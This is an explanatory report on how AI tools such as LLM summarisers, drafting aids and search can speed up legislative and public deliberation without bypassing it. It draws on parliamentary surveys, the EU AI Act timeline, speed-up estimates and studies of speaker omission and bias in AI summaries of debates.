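# Using AI to speed up legislative and public deliberation without bypassing it

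## How legislatures deliberate, and why fast AI progress puts them under pressure

A legislature is an elected body that makes laws, such as the US Congress, the UK Parliament or the German Bundestag. Most legislatures need months to pass an ordinary law, and many laws take years. AI may change weapons, jobs and government faster than that, and the important decisions would then fall to whoever can act quickly, usually ministers, officials and companies. One proposed remedy is to give legislatures and the public their own AI tools to summarise hearings, draft bills, sort evidence and let thousands of citizens discuss a question within days. Whether this helps depends on whether legislatures use the tools to complete the steps of lawmaking faster or to skip them.

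Most of the steps exist to enable deliberation, which means weighing reasons with others, and being open to changing one's mind, before deciding together.

### The life of a bill

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes legislative procedure as the formal steps by which legislators propose, debate, amend and vote on bills. The order and names of these steps vary by country, but an invented example can show most of them. Suppose a government wants companies to report serious accidents involving their AI systems.

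The policy idea may come from a ministry, a party manifesto, a campaign group or a scandal. Ministers and officials argue over what counts as "serious" and which regulator should receive the reports, and much of the bargaining is over before the legislature sees any text. The public has some influence through elections and campaigns. In many countries, the ministry also publishes its plan and invites public comments, a process called a consultation. Some governments also convene a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

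Specialist lawyers then write the bill, the text of the proposed law. They are not supposed to make policy, but their questions often expose gaps in it. For example, a drafter might ask whether "company" includes a university laboratory, and officials who may never have considered this then have to decide. The public has almost no part in this stage unless the government publishes a draft.

Next, a minister or an ordinary member introduces the bill. In many chambers this is a formality, but a debate on the general principle may follow, in which the opposition has to respond publicly to the bill's text.

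Detailed scrutiny mostly happens in committee, where a small group of members goes through the bill and may call witnesses or invite written evidence. This is the main formal way for outsiders to contribute, though organisations and experts use it far more than ordinary residents do. Practice differs even within one chamber. In the UK House of Commons, according to PSA Parliaments, a network of scholars who study legislatures, the parties appoint a temporary committee for each bill, and taking evidence is optional. MPs elect colleagues from their own party to the permanent select committees, which scrutinise government departments and tend to be more independent-minded. A bill on AI accidents could therefore get less outside evidence than a select committee inquiry into the same subject.

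Members propose amendments in committee and again before the whole chamber, known as the plenary. If a member persuades colleagues that a bill's two-day deadline is too short for a small firm, they change it. The chamber then votes on the disputed amendments and on the bill as a whole. Party leaders have usually settled how most members will vote by this point, so the final debate seldom changes anyone's mind, but it tends to put reasons on the public record.

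In some countries the bill then starts again in a second chamber. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026), or IPU, the world organisation of national parliaments, counts two chambers in 82 of 189 parliaments. The chambers usually have to agree on one text, and a bill may travel between them several times. Alberto Mencarelli, in *Refinement Is All You Need*, describes this passage from committee to plenary and from one chamber to the other as refinement, with every stage meant to improve the text. Finally the bill goes to the head of state to be signed. The British monarch's assent is a formality, but a US president can veto the bill, and Congress can then pass it only with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

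### Acceleration and bypass

Acceleration means shortening a deliberative step while the same people still carry it out and answer for it. If software indexes 900 written submissions on the accident bill overnight, and the committee's members still weigh the arguments in them, the software has accelerated the committee's work. Bypass means reaching a binding decision without that step, by decree, by delegation or by letting a machine decide. A government that imposes the reporting duty by emergency decree has bypassed the legislature. A committee that adopts whatever an AI system recommends has also bypassed it, even if the recommendation is good.

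Much of this software is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can summarise, draft, classify and answer questions. An LLM produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, so its sentences can sound fluent and confident and still be false.

The European Parliament took a similar position on 12 November 2026. It voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, to adopt a resolution that accepts AI as a support for EU lawmaking. The members also held that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

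Long before AI, legislatures used fast-track legislation, meaning bills passed on a much shorter timetable than normal. Members sometimes agree to the hurry in return for a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Fast-tracking falls between speeding up deliberation and bypassing it, because a bill may go through every formal step with only a few hours of debate. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, warns that governments can use control of the agenda and of speaking time to bury opposition proposals or cut off debate. Every legislature has rules on these matters, and International IDEA says they attract would-be autocrats because they are powerful and few people notice them. A legislature that gets used to hurrying for good reasons makes it easier for a later government to abuse the same procedure.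 Some delay is also valuable in its own right.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast institutions respond. The POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit that helps legislatures modernise, describes it more fully as institutions falling behind in their ability to understand, adopt, regulate and oversee technology (quoted in Modern Parliament's *Where the Pacing Problem Becomes Visible*). A parliament can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, it might pass a competent law on AI while its own staff have no approved AI tool.

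In *Congress vs. the "Pacing Problem[s]"*, Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation recounts working with the political scientists Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling on a task force that advised a congressional committee on modernisation. They first saw the pacing problem as a single gap between Congress and the technology around it, but soon concluded that Congress had three gaps. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, now works with POPVOX to apply the same three-layer scheme to parliaments in general. Franklin De Vrieze (2026) of WFD describes it in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process, not just a tech project*.

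The external layer is the familiar problem of parliaments struggling to keep up with technologies that society already uses. In the invented example, companies would have put AI systems into hospitals and banks well before any committee had defined what counts as an accident.

The second layer lies inside government. Executives, meaning ministries and agencies, often adopt AI early to deliver services, design policy or enforce rules, while legislatures lag in their ability to scrutinise that use. De Vrieze argues that this reinforces executives' existing dominance. A ministry with good tools can produce more drafts, longer impact assessments and quicker rebuttals, but the committee overseeing it has the same few staff to read them. If a parliament avoids AI, the ministries it oversees will speed up anyway, and its own procedure will look more and more like the obstacle. Confidence in parliamentary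 oversight is already low. In 2023, according to the OECD, 38% of people in its member countries thought it likely that their parliament could effectively hold the government to account, and 40% thought it unlikely.

The internal layer consists of parliaments' own computer systems, data and routines. Many are fragmented, some still run on paper, and modern analytical tools often cannot work with them. De Vrieze cites the IPU's 2024 survey, in which over 70% of parliaments published legislative information online but fewer than half had data systems that work together well enough to support advanced analysis. A tool that compares an amendment with the law in force needs both texts in machine-readable form, and a parliament that lacks such texts will get little from a better model.

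### Why the gap could widen quickly

Legislatures have lived with the pacing problem since before AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it could become far worse within a few years. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI can do the work of human researchers and so drives technological progress much faster than people could.

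MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it, and estimate that, if current trends hold until AI matches human researchers, AI research effort will then be growing about 25-fold a year. That figure is the product of two trends: the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of given ability improves about tenfold. AI's growth rate has little effect on total research while AI contributes little, but it accounts for nearly all of the total's growth once the two efforts are equal. If people and AI each supplied one unit of research this year, next year's total would be about 26 units, with people supplying barely more than one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth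 of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade.

People and institutions would not speed up to match fast AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would probably have taken a very different and riskier course.

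Fast AI progress may require decisions about how to control new weapons of mass destruction, who may claim resources in space, and what rights digital beings should have. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, and they would come in quick succession. Legislatures would find this especially difficult because they normally correct a bad law by watching it fail and then amending it. That process takes years, and it can't correct a decision that is irreversible.

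MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that sufficiently capable AI could handle some of these choices itself. They argue that others will arrive before there is any AI that people could safely trust with them, and that some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, are feasible only if the work starts beforehand. They therefore want people to build, test and integrate AI tools for collective decision-making now, so that the tools are in wide use when an intelligence explosion comes. Early use would let parliamentary staff learn how often a summarising tool is wrong before they need it in a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse still do not expect the tools to let deliberation keep pace with AI progress, because even with superintelligent advisers, good decisions would be limited by the speed of human thinking and by institutional timetables.

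The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption by organisations that first have to change their habits, rules and staffing. They argue that adoption sets the pace, so the economic and social effects will take decades. As one precedent, they cite factories, which gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took a generation or more. If AI follows that course, ordinary procedure is fast enough for most purposes, and a legislature can hold its hearings, pass a law and amend it later.

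How much time a legislature has depends on what forces the decision. Slow adoption gives it time when the effect depends on millions of firms and households changing what they do, as with employment law or schools. It gives much less time when a single actor is enough, such as one group with a new weapon or one government with automated surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about these cases, though they concede that progress will be slower wherever research needs slow or expensive experiments, as drug development does. Both views could well be right about different bills.

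A parliament can test AI tools on ordinary business without first settling the dispute, because the tests are worthwhile on either view. Permanently shortening debates, however, would do more harm than good if Narayanan and Kapoor turn out to be right.

### How far parliaments have adopted AI

In July 2026, the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) reported preliminary survey data in which 88% of parliaments said they used AI. Survey responses were due by 15 February, so the figure describes the start of the year. The full World e-Parliament Report came out in mid-November and draws on 118 chambers in 89 countries, as Rey (2026) notes in *Governance, Data, Technology*, but the 88% should still be treated as preliminary. It also counts parliaments that only use AI to transcribe debates alongside those that draft with an LLM. Few parliaments seem to be advanced users. The IPU's *From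 vision to action* (2026) describes a poll at a November 2025 conference in Kuala Lumpur in which no participant claimed to have reached an advanced level.

The most detailed evidence on what the tools do comes from Europe. COSAC (2026), the conference of the EU affairs committees of national parliaments and the European Parliament, received 36 replies to a questionnaire that closed in February. Twenty-seven respondents had bought or built at least one AI tool, and two of them had done both. Four were considering it and five had no plans. Thirty answered a further question about purpose and could choose several options.

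| Purpose of the AI tools | Respondents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research and finding information | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing citizens' correspondence | 0 |

On these figures, parliaments use AI mainly for the paperwork around deliberation and much less for examining the bills themselves. But respondents evidently interpreted the option of analysing legislative proposals in different ways, since the French National Assembly told COSAC that it sorts and classifies amendments with AI, yet it is not among the five that reported such analysis. The zero for correspondence covers parliaments' official tools, while members' own offices answer many of the letters. The IPU found that AI use in parliaments is often informal and undeclared, with members and staff using unapproved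 tools, so some citizens' letters have probably already been handled with a chatbot. On how parliaments govern such use, Rey points out that the IPU's own report finds accountability for AI "largely unaddressed".

Parliaments are wary of AI. Of the 33 respondents to COSAC's question about risks, 26 named accuracy or reliability, 22 named data protection and legal or ethical concerns, and 16 named money. The Italian Senate added that members might use AI for procedural obstruction, which would slow bills down. On benefits, 24 of 33 respondents reported that AI saved time in drafting or research. These reports are impressions, because COSAC didn't ask for measurements. The Danish parliament replied that its tools were too new for it to know.

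## Finding which delays AI can shorten

Most of the parliaments that answered COSAC's question about benefits believed that AI saved staff time in drafting or research. But saving a clerk an hour helps a law pass sooner only if the bill was waiting for that clerk. Often the bill is waiting for something else, such as a deal between parties or time for debate in the chamber.

### How long bills take

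Most EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024), laws completed under this ordinary legislative procedure between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if the two institutions agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second. In France, the Sénat's *Rapport d'activité 2015* gives an average of 263 days for that year. Feldman and Brandstater (2023) calculate that the average Canadian government bill took over 250 days just before the pandemic, the longest in decades, but the same parliament then passed a Covid bill in one day.

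Averages like these cannot show what caused the delay, though figures for each stage help a little. In Ukraine, the Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Passage of draft laws during the 14th session* reports 382 days from registration to adoption at second reading, 264 of them between the first and second readings. During those 264 days, a committee might have been sorting amendments, arguing over them or waiting for the chamber. The French report offers weak evidence that paperwork did not determine how long laws took to pass in France. Senators tabled 11,311 amendments for the chamber in 2015, 73% more than the year before, yet the average time to pass a law stayed stable. However, a few heavily amended bills could account for the rise.

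### Making a time budget

A time budget assigns every calendar day between a bill's start and finish to whatever the bill was waiting for that day. The dates come from the official record, but clerks, drafters and party managers have to supply the reasons, ideally while they still remember them. The table shows an invented budget for the AI accident reporting bill, which took 300 days.

| What the bill was waiting for | Days | Example |
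|---|---|---|
| Text work | 90 | Staff transcribe hearings, summarise submissions, draft clauses and compare versions |
| Human thought and discussion | 40 | Members question witnesses and debate the bill |
| Bargaining | 80 | Parties trade a longer deadline for a wider definition of "serious" |
| A slot on the agenda | 40 | The bill is ready but the chamber is busy |
| Notice periods | 50 | The rules give outsiders time to read the text and respond |

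The budget counts calendar days rather than hours of work. If a clerk spends three days summarising evidence during a 14-day notice period, the budget assigns all 14 days to the notice period, because a faster clerk would not bring the vote forward. When tasks run in parallel, the budget counts only the slowest one.

Drafting is the hardest item to classify. The British Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) explains that one government lawyer usually drafts and a second checks, and that the first draft normally goes to the ministry with a letter full of questions. Officials may have to consult their minister, other ministries and outside groups before they can answer and drafting can continue. Several rounds may follow. An LLM could produce each draft in minutes, but the days a draft waits while the ministry decides what it wants should be classified as thought or bargaining.

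Bills can wait a long time for a place on the agenda. British ministries submit about twice as many bids for bills as there are slots, according to the Cabinet Office, and the bidding may open nine or ten months before the parliamentary session. Government bills tend to get at most a third of the time in the Commons chamber. Even a bill with a slot may wait. A year into the 2022–23 session, the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, counted 51 government bills, of which 22 had become law and three had not begun scrutiny. AI might lengthen the wait, because ministries that draft faster will have more bills ready for the same amount of parliamentary time.

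Debate itself takes little time. According to *How long does it typically take to pass a bill*, from Australia's Parliamentary Education Office, one of the longest debates took just over 56 hours in the Senate, on a 1997 native title bill. Debates that long are spread over weeks or months because a chamber has other business and sits only on some days.

Notice periods are the easiest delay to measure. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual gaps between the stages of a British bill. In the Commons, they are two weeks before the first debate, a week or ten days before committee, and another week before the whole chamber considers amendments. In the Lords, they are two weekends, 14 days and 14 days, with three more sitting days before the final reading. Even if the debates took no time, the gaps would add up to ten or eleven weeks. The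 main provisions then normally take effect after another two months. Software cannot shorten these waits, but Parliament can agree to set the gaps aside, as it did to pass the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 in one day.

### The speed-up formula

Once a legislature has a time budget, it can estimate what faster text work would achieve:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the share AI speeds up shrinks to p/s. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, and computer engineers use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

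In the invented budget, text work takes 90 of the 300 days, so p is 0.3. If AI makes text work ten times faster, it takes nine days and the whole bill takes 219, a speed-up of 1.37. Making text work instant would save only nine more days, for a speed-up of 1.43, while halving the 40-day wait for a slot would save 20. Even instant text tools could not double the speed of the whole process on their own unless text work took up at least half the time.

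The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, so it probably overstates the speed-up from AI. If staff need 15 extra days to check the output for errors, the bill takes 234 days and the speed-up falls to 1.28. The other steps could also take longer if AI makes it easier to propose amendments or send in long submissions.

Software companies have already faced this problem. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. It combines records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that write code alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. But Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker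 productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that the extra code led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. People still had to review, test and approve the work, and they did this in much the same way as before.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one they replace each other fairly readily. At 0.25, more AI does little to make up for a shortage of human reviewers. As a rough check, the formula gives 1.3 times as many releases for coding that is 2.8 times as fast if coding makes up about 36% of the work.

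According to Eastwood, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to the late steps where work piles up. A parliament can move clerks from transcription to checking. Making teams smaller suits a parliament less well, because a smaller committee represents fewer voters and parties.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took 1,198 days from the European Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to its entry into force on 1 August 2024. That was more than twice the 17-month average for laws settled at first reading, as the AI Act was.

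| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 784 | Parliament and Council each work out a position |
| 14 June to 9 December 2023 | 178 | The institutions bargain over a common text |
| 9 December 2023 to 12 July 2024 | 216 | Officials finish, check and translate the text; the institutions vote, sign and publish |
| 12 July to 1 August 2024 | 20 | Notice before entry into force |

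The first 26 months included all kinds of delay. Parliament's committees argued until December 2021 over which of them would lead, and members later tabled more than 3,000 amendments, which staff had to sort and compare. Meanwhile, the governments negotiated in the Council and settled their position on 6 December 2022. Parliament took six months longer to settle its own, so a tool that helped only the Council would not have made the Act pass any sooner.

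The next six months went almost entirely to bargaining. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met in five rounds of talks, known as trilogues, the last of which ran for three days. The hardest disputes were over police use of facial recognition and rules for the most capable AI models.

Text work dominated only the seven months after the deal, when officials turned political compromises into legal articles and specialist lawyers checked that the law meant the same in all 24 official languages. Counting all 216 days as text work overstates it, because they include votes and some last-minute resistance from governments. Even so, p would be only 0.18, and instant text work would have made the Act just 1.22 times as fast. If a quarter of the first 26 months also went on text work, the maximum speedup rises to about 1.5 times.

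AI changed a great deal in the meantime. When the Commission made its proposal, few people outside the field had used an LLM, and the draft regulated AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. These models could write essays, code or legal advice, so rules based on a single intended purpose didn't suit them. Parliament added duties for the companies that build such models. The final Act has a separate chapter on these models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk.

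If the Act had taken the average 17 months, the EU would have finished it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Its rules for general-purpose models would probably have been much weaker, and it would have needed an amendment almost at once. The delay did some good, but by luck, since nobody had planned to wait for ChatGPT. The Act as adopted also gave companies until August 2026 to comply with most of its duties. That notice period, which began when the Act entered into force, was more than three times as long as the seven months of finishing work.

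### Disagreement and better information

Many people who work in politics would object that bills are slow mainly when politicians disagree, so looking for delays that AI can shorten misses the point. They are probably right about contested bills, but the objection is weaker for routine ones, which can wait for months without anyone opposing them. The AI Act seems to support their view, as does the number of trilogues. There were 973 between 2019 and 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), although the institutions concluded 118 of 415 laws without any. In France, the government used the accelerated procedure, which cuts the number of readings, for almost all its bills in the 2024–25 session. Yet the Sénat reports that the average time to adopt a law was at its highest, close to the level of 2021–22. Disagreement is a plausible cause,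 because France had no governing majority that year. But the government's fall in December 2024 also disrupted the agenda, and the two chambers eventually agreed on more than 98% of the texts they adopted.

Better information could shorten some of the bargaining as well. Suppose two parties are arguing over whether a two-day deadline for reporting AI accidents would ruin small firms. If staff can use AI to collect what similar duties have cost in aviation and medicine, the parties may settle in a week what would otherwise take a month. In the invented budget, cutting the 80 days of bargaining by a quarter saves 20 days. Combined with tenfold faster text work, this reduces the total time for the bill to 199 days, a speed-up of 1.51.

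Such help works only where the parties disagree about facts. If one party wants companies to pay for accidents and the other wants the state to pay, an accurate estimate of the cost may make both of them fight harder. Negotiators also hold out because they don't know how much the other side will concede, and the other side has a strong incentive to hide it.

Trust also matters, and building it is hard to speed up. When the pandemic forced EU negotiators to meet online, the European Parliament found that the atmosphere of trust differed from that of face-to-face talks. Parliament still adopted 176 laws under the ordinary procedure by the end of 2021, 24 more than in the same part of the previous term. These figures suggest that remote bargaining can work when necessary. They don't show that it was faster, because an unusual batch of 41 proposals may explain the increase.

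The remaining days would matter a lot if technological progress sped up sharply. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals on governing very fast growth, gives a thirtyfold acceleration as an example. At that pace, the 210 days left after instant text work would contain roughly 17 years of technological change at today's rate. Forethought expects strong incentives to hand negotiation and persuasion to AI as well as drafting. Those incentives would grow as text work got faster, because people would then account for nearly all the remaining delay.

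## Summarising hearings and debates

In COSAC's survey, parliaments used AI most often for drafting or summarising documents. An LLM can summarise a three-hour hearing in minutes, and members who missed it may rely on the summary when they question a minister or vote.

A summary can mislead readers by leaving out a speaker or an argument (omission) or by attributing to a speaker something they did not say (misrepresentation). Omissions are harder to catch because a reader who was not there has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

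### From audio to summary

Suppose a committee has just heard six witnesses on the AI accident reporting bill. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text, which staff then correct. Frappier and Evraire (2026), in *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions*, report that the software gives the Canadian House of Commons a draft sooner, but that editing still takes a lot of effort, partly because speakers mix English and French. Davies (2026), a senior UK House of Commons official, writes in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* that she knows of no parliament that has saved money this way, though the German Bundestag has expanded its services. However, the IPU describes one parliament that used speech recognition to clear almost all its overdue transcripts within ten months.

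The software then has to match each stretch of speech to a name. If it credits a witness's warning to the member who asked the question, even a perfect summary of the transcript will misrepresent both people. An attendance list and a log of whose microphone was on make such mistakes less likely.

Next, an LLM summarises each speech separately. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses a template with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposals and two or three quotations. For example, on the issue of the two-day reporting deadline, a witness from a small software firm might accept the duty to report but oppose the deadline (position) because her firm has only five staff (argument), and suggest ten days instead (proposal).

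The LLM then combines these short summaries into one text. Most omissions probably happen at this step, because two pages cannot hold everything. The IPU lists proportional coverage as one measure of such a tool's success. But coverage could be proportional to speaking time, party seats or the number of distinct arguments, so a clerk has to choose one before judging the result.

Finally, a person checks the draft, and each claim should link to the passage in the record that supports it. The French National Assembly requires staff to verify all AI-assisted work and to tell members that they used AI, according to the IPU's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes a system for the Italian Chamber of Deputies in which the LLM inserts a placeholder pointing to a position in the transcript instead of writing the quotation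 itself. Ordinary software then copies the words from the transcript, so the quotations are exact, though a reader may still need the link to see them in context.

### ParlBrief and Parlex

Canada's innovation department built ParlBrief to help staff report on parliamentary committees. According to *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* (Hemmadi, 2025), staff must send senior officials a summary within three hours of a meeting's end, which often means overtime. They paste a web link to the meeting into ParlBrief and get a transcript and a draft summary about 15 minutes later. The tool also rates the tone of the discussion. Staff use this material to write the report, and a manager reviews it.

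In February 2025, before the pilot began in May, the department forecast in an internal memo that ParlBrief would save an hour per report and 520 hours a year. Those figures imply 520 reports a year, but Parliament's 46 standing committees generate more than 90 a week when it is busy, so the estimate probably covers only one department's share of the work. The first testers ran ParlBrief on old meetings and compared its summaries with human ones.

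In *The ParlBrief Transcription Tool, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, a talk published by the Canada School of Public Service in May 2026, the official Kelly Fletcher called ParlBrief's summaries generally quite accurate. But she said they were repetitive, came only in English, and missed important details of complex motions. The last fault is serious because the committee votes on motions. ParlBrief was still in testing, with no date for wider release.

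The British government's Parlex is mainly a search tool. It finds passages by meaning as well as exact wording, so a search for "reporting accidents" can also find a speech about "notifying failures". An LLM can then summarise the results with links to the sources. *Parlex* (2025), the official description by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tells users to verify summaries against the original speeches and never treat them as definitive. According to the government's *Building better government*, Parlex has over 700 active users, and the parliamentary record grows by 500 pages a day.

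The evidence that Parlex saves time is thin, as it comes from interviews with only three users. They needed one to three minutes to research a member of parliament and guessed that the task would otherwise have taken 30 to 60 minutes. The page reporting this, *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, presents Parlex as a way to learn how Parliament might react to a policy and to plan how to handle it. In *Government*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray (2025) denied that Parlex was a new forecasting system but listed "parliamentary handling" among its purposes.

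ParlBrief and Parlex both serve the executive. Producing a Canadian department's report on a committee meeting an hour sooner helps officials respond to the committee, but it does not make lawmaking faster because no bill waits for the report. A British minister who knows which members have doubts about a bill can amend it to meet their concerns or prepare rebuttals. Either might be useful, but members questioning that minister need their own tools. Some legislatures are building them. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *New Hansard search features now available* (2026) announces an AI search of its debates that accepts ordinary questions. The British government has published the code that connects LLMs to the parliamentary record, so the opposition could use it too.

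Officials in the UK House of Commons also use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise material. In *House of Commons*, a written answer on behalf of the body that runs the House, Nick Smith (2025) said that the body keeps no records of how people use the tool. Without these records, the House cannot tell how often the summaries leave someone out.

### Who gets left out

Cunningham, Cross and Greene ran the most detailed test of this problem. They used 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. They wanted to compare summaries of the original speeches with summaries of the English translations, so they chose debates from before Parliament stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised both versions of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries.

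The standard summary scores ROUGE-2 and BERTScore were no use for this purpose because neither checks who said what. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with its source, and BERTScore compares words by meaning. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate about office spending in which John strongly supports buying more doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead.

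| Summary of the doughnut debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard scores rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions. To get the scores in the final column, Cunningham and colleagues gave a separate model only the summary, had it reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with that person's speech. If the summary never mentions Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and the score for him is zero.

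BERTScore's two parts roughly separate omissions from misrepresentations. Recall measures how much of the speech has a match in the reconstruction, so omissions lower it. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction has a match in the speech, so misrepresentations lower it.

The method depends on the separate model reading summaries correctly. Three human experts checked its work for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions accurate. Repeating the exercise with three other models gave similar scores. BERTScore is less reliable. Even speaker by speaker, the accurate paraphrase scores only 0.06 higher than the swapped opinions, so the scores are better for comparing groups of speakers than for judging a single summary.

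#### Speaking order

When a model summarised a whole debate in one go, a speaker's score depended heavily on when they spoke. Cunningham and colleagues describe the pattern with a regression:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through the debate (x = 0.5), the right-hand side is −1.55, which gives a score of 0.17. The table shows the scores that the published coefficients imply for all five models, for summaries made in one go and for the most elaborate staged method.

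| Model | One go: start, middle, end | In stages: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The two Claude models favoured early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are small enough to run on a parliament's own computers, favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a much weaker order effect, with a β₁ of −0.841, about a fifth the size of Claude Sonnet 4's.

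Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the order effect in any of them. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse, lowering the implied score in the middle of a debate from 0.42 to 0.28.

Staged summarisation worked better. The model first filled in the template for each speech, then wrote separate summaries of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and finally merged those four into one. This reduced the order effect in every model, but partly because early speakers fared worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the opening speaker lost 0.09, while speakers in the middle gained only 0.03. Skipping the four thematic summaries was risky with the small models. Without them, Phi-4's implied score rose to 0.55 for the last speaker and stayed at 0.08 for those in the middle. A parliament that splits up the task should therefore still test the result.

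#### Language and party

Members who spoke less widely used languages also scored lower, and summarising in stages did not fix this. Cunningham and colleagues sorted languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough measure of how much text the models had learned from. They expected official English translations to remove the penalty, but it remained. The translations may have lost some meaning, since Parliament often translated through a third language. The penalty may also come from the scoring, which compares English text with the original speech and works less well for rare languages. These languages also had few speeches in the sample. The language penalty therefore seems less certain than the order effect, which was also larger.

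Claude's summaries covered parties left of centre more fully than others. Phi-4's summaries had the same gap once staging reduced the number of speakers they left out. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries omitted more of what other parties said but did not distort it more. The regression for party adjusts for speaking order but not for language or length of speech, so political bias in the models may not explain the whole gap, though the omissions disadvantage the affected members whatever the cause.

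### Tests of newer models

Newer models have superseded the five in this study. GPT-5's results suggest that the order effect may shrink as models improve, and it may be largely gone in the latest ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on these newer models, but two studies from 2026 test related problems.

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, examine whether summaries preserve the balance of a debate. They link each argument to the provision or other argument it supports or attacks, then calculate each provision's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. Each provision starts at 0.5, and supporting arguments raise its strength while opposing ones lower it. They apply this method to two European Parliament debates and to summaries of those debates by a larger and a smaller Claude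 model.

One provision called for the EU's better regulation programme to continue. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which indicates slight opposition, and 0.54 in the larger model's summary. It scored 0.89 in the smaller model's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and only one opposing argument. A reader of that summary would have thought the disputed provision was popular. The BERTScores for all four summaries were between 0.82 and 0.84, so they barely reflected this difference.

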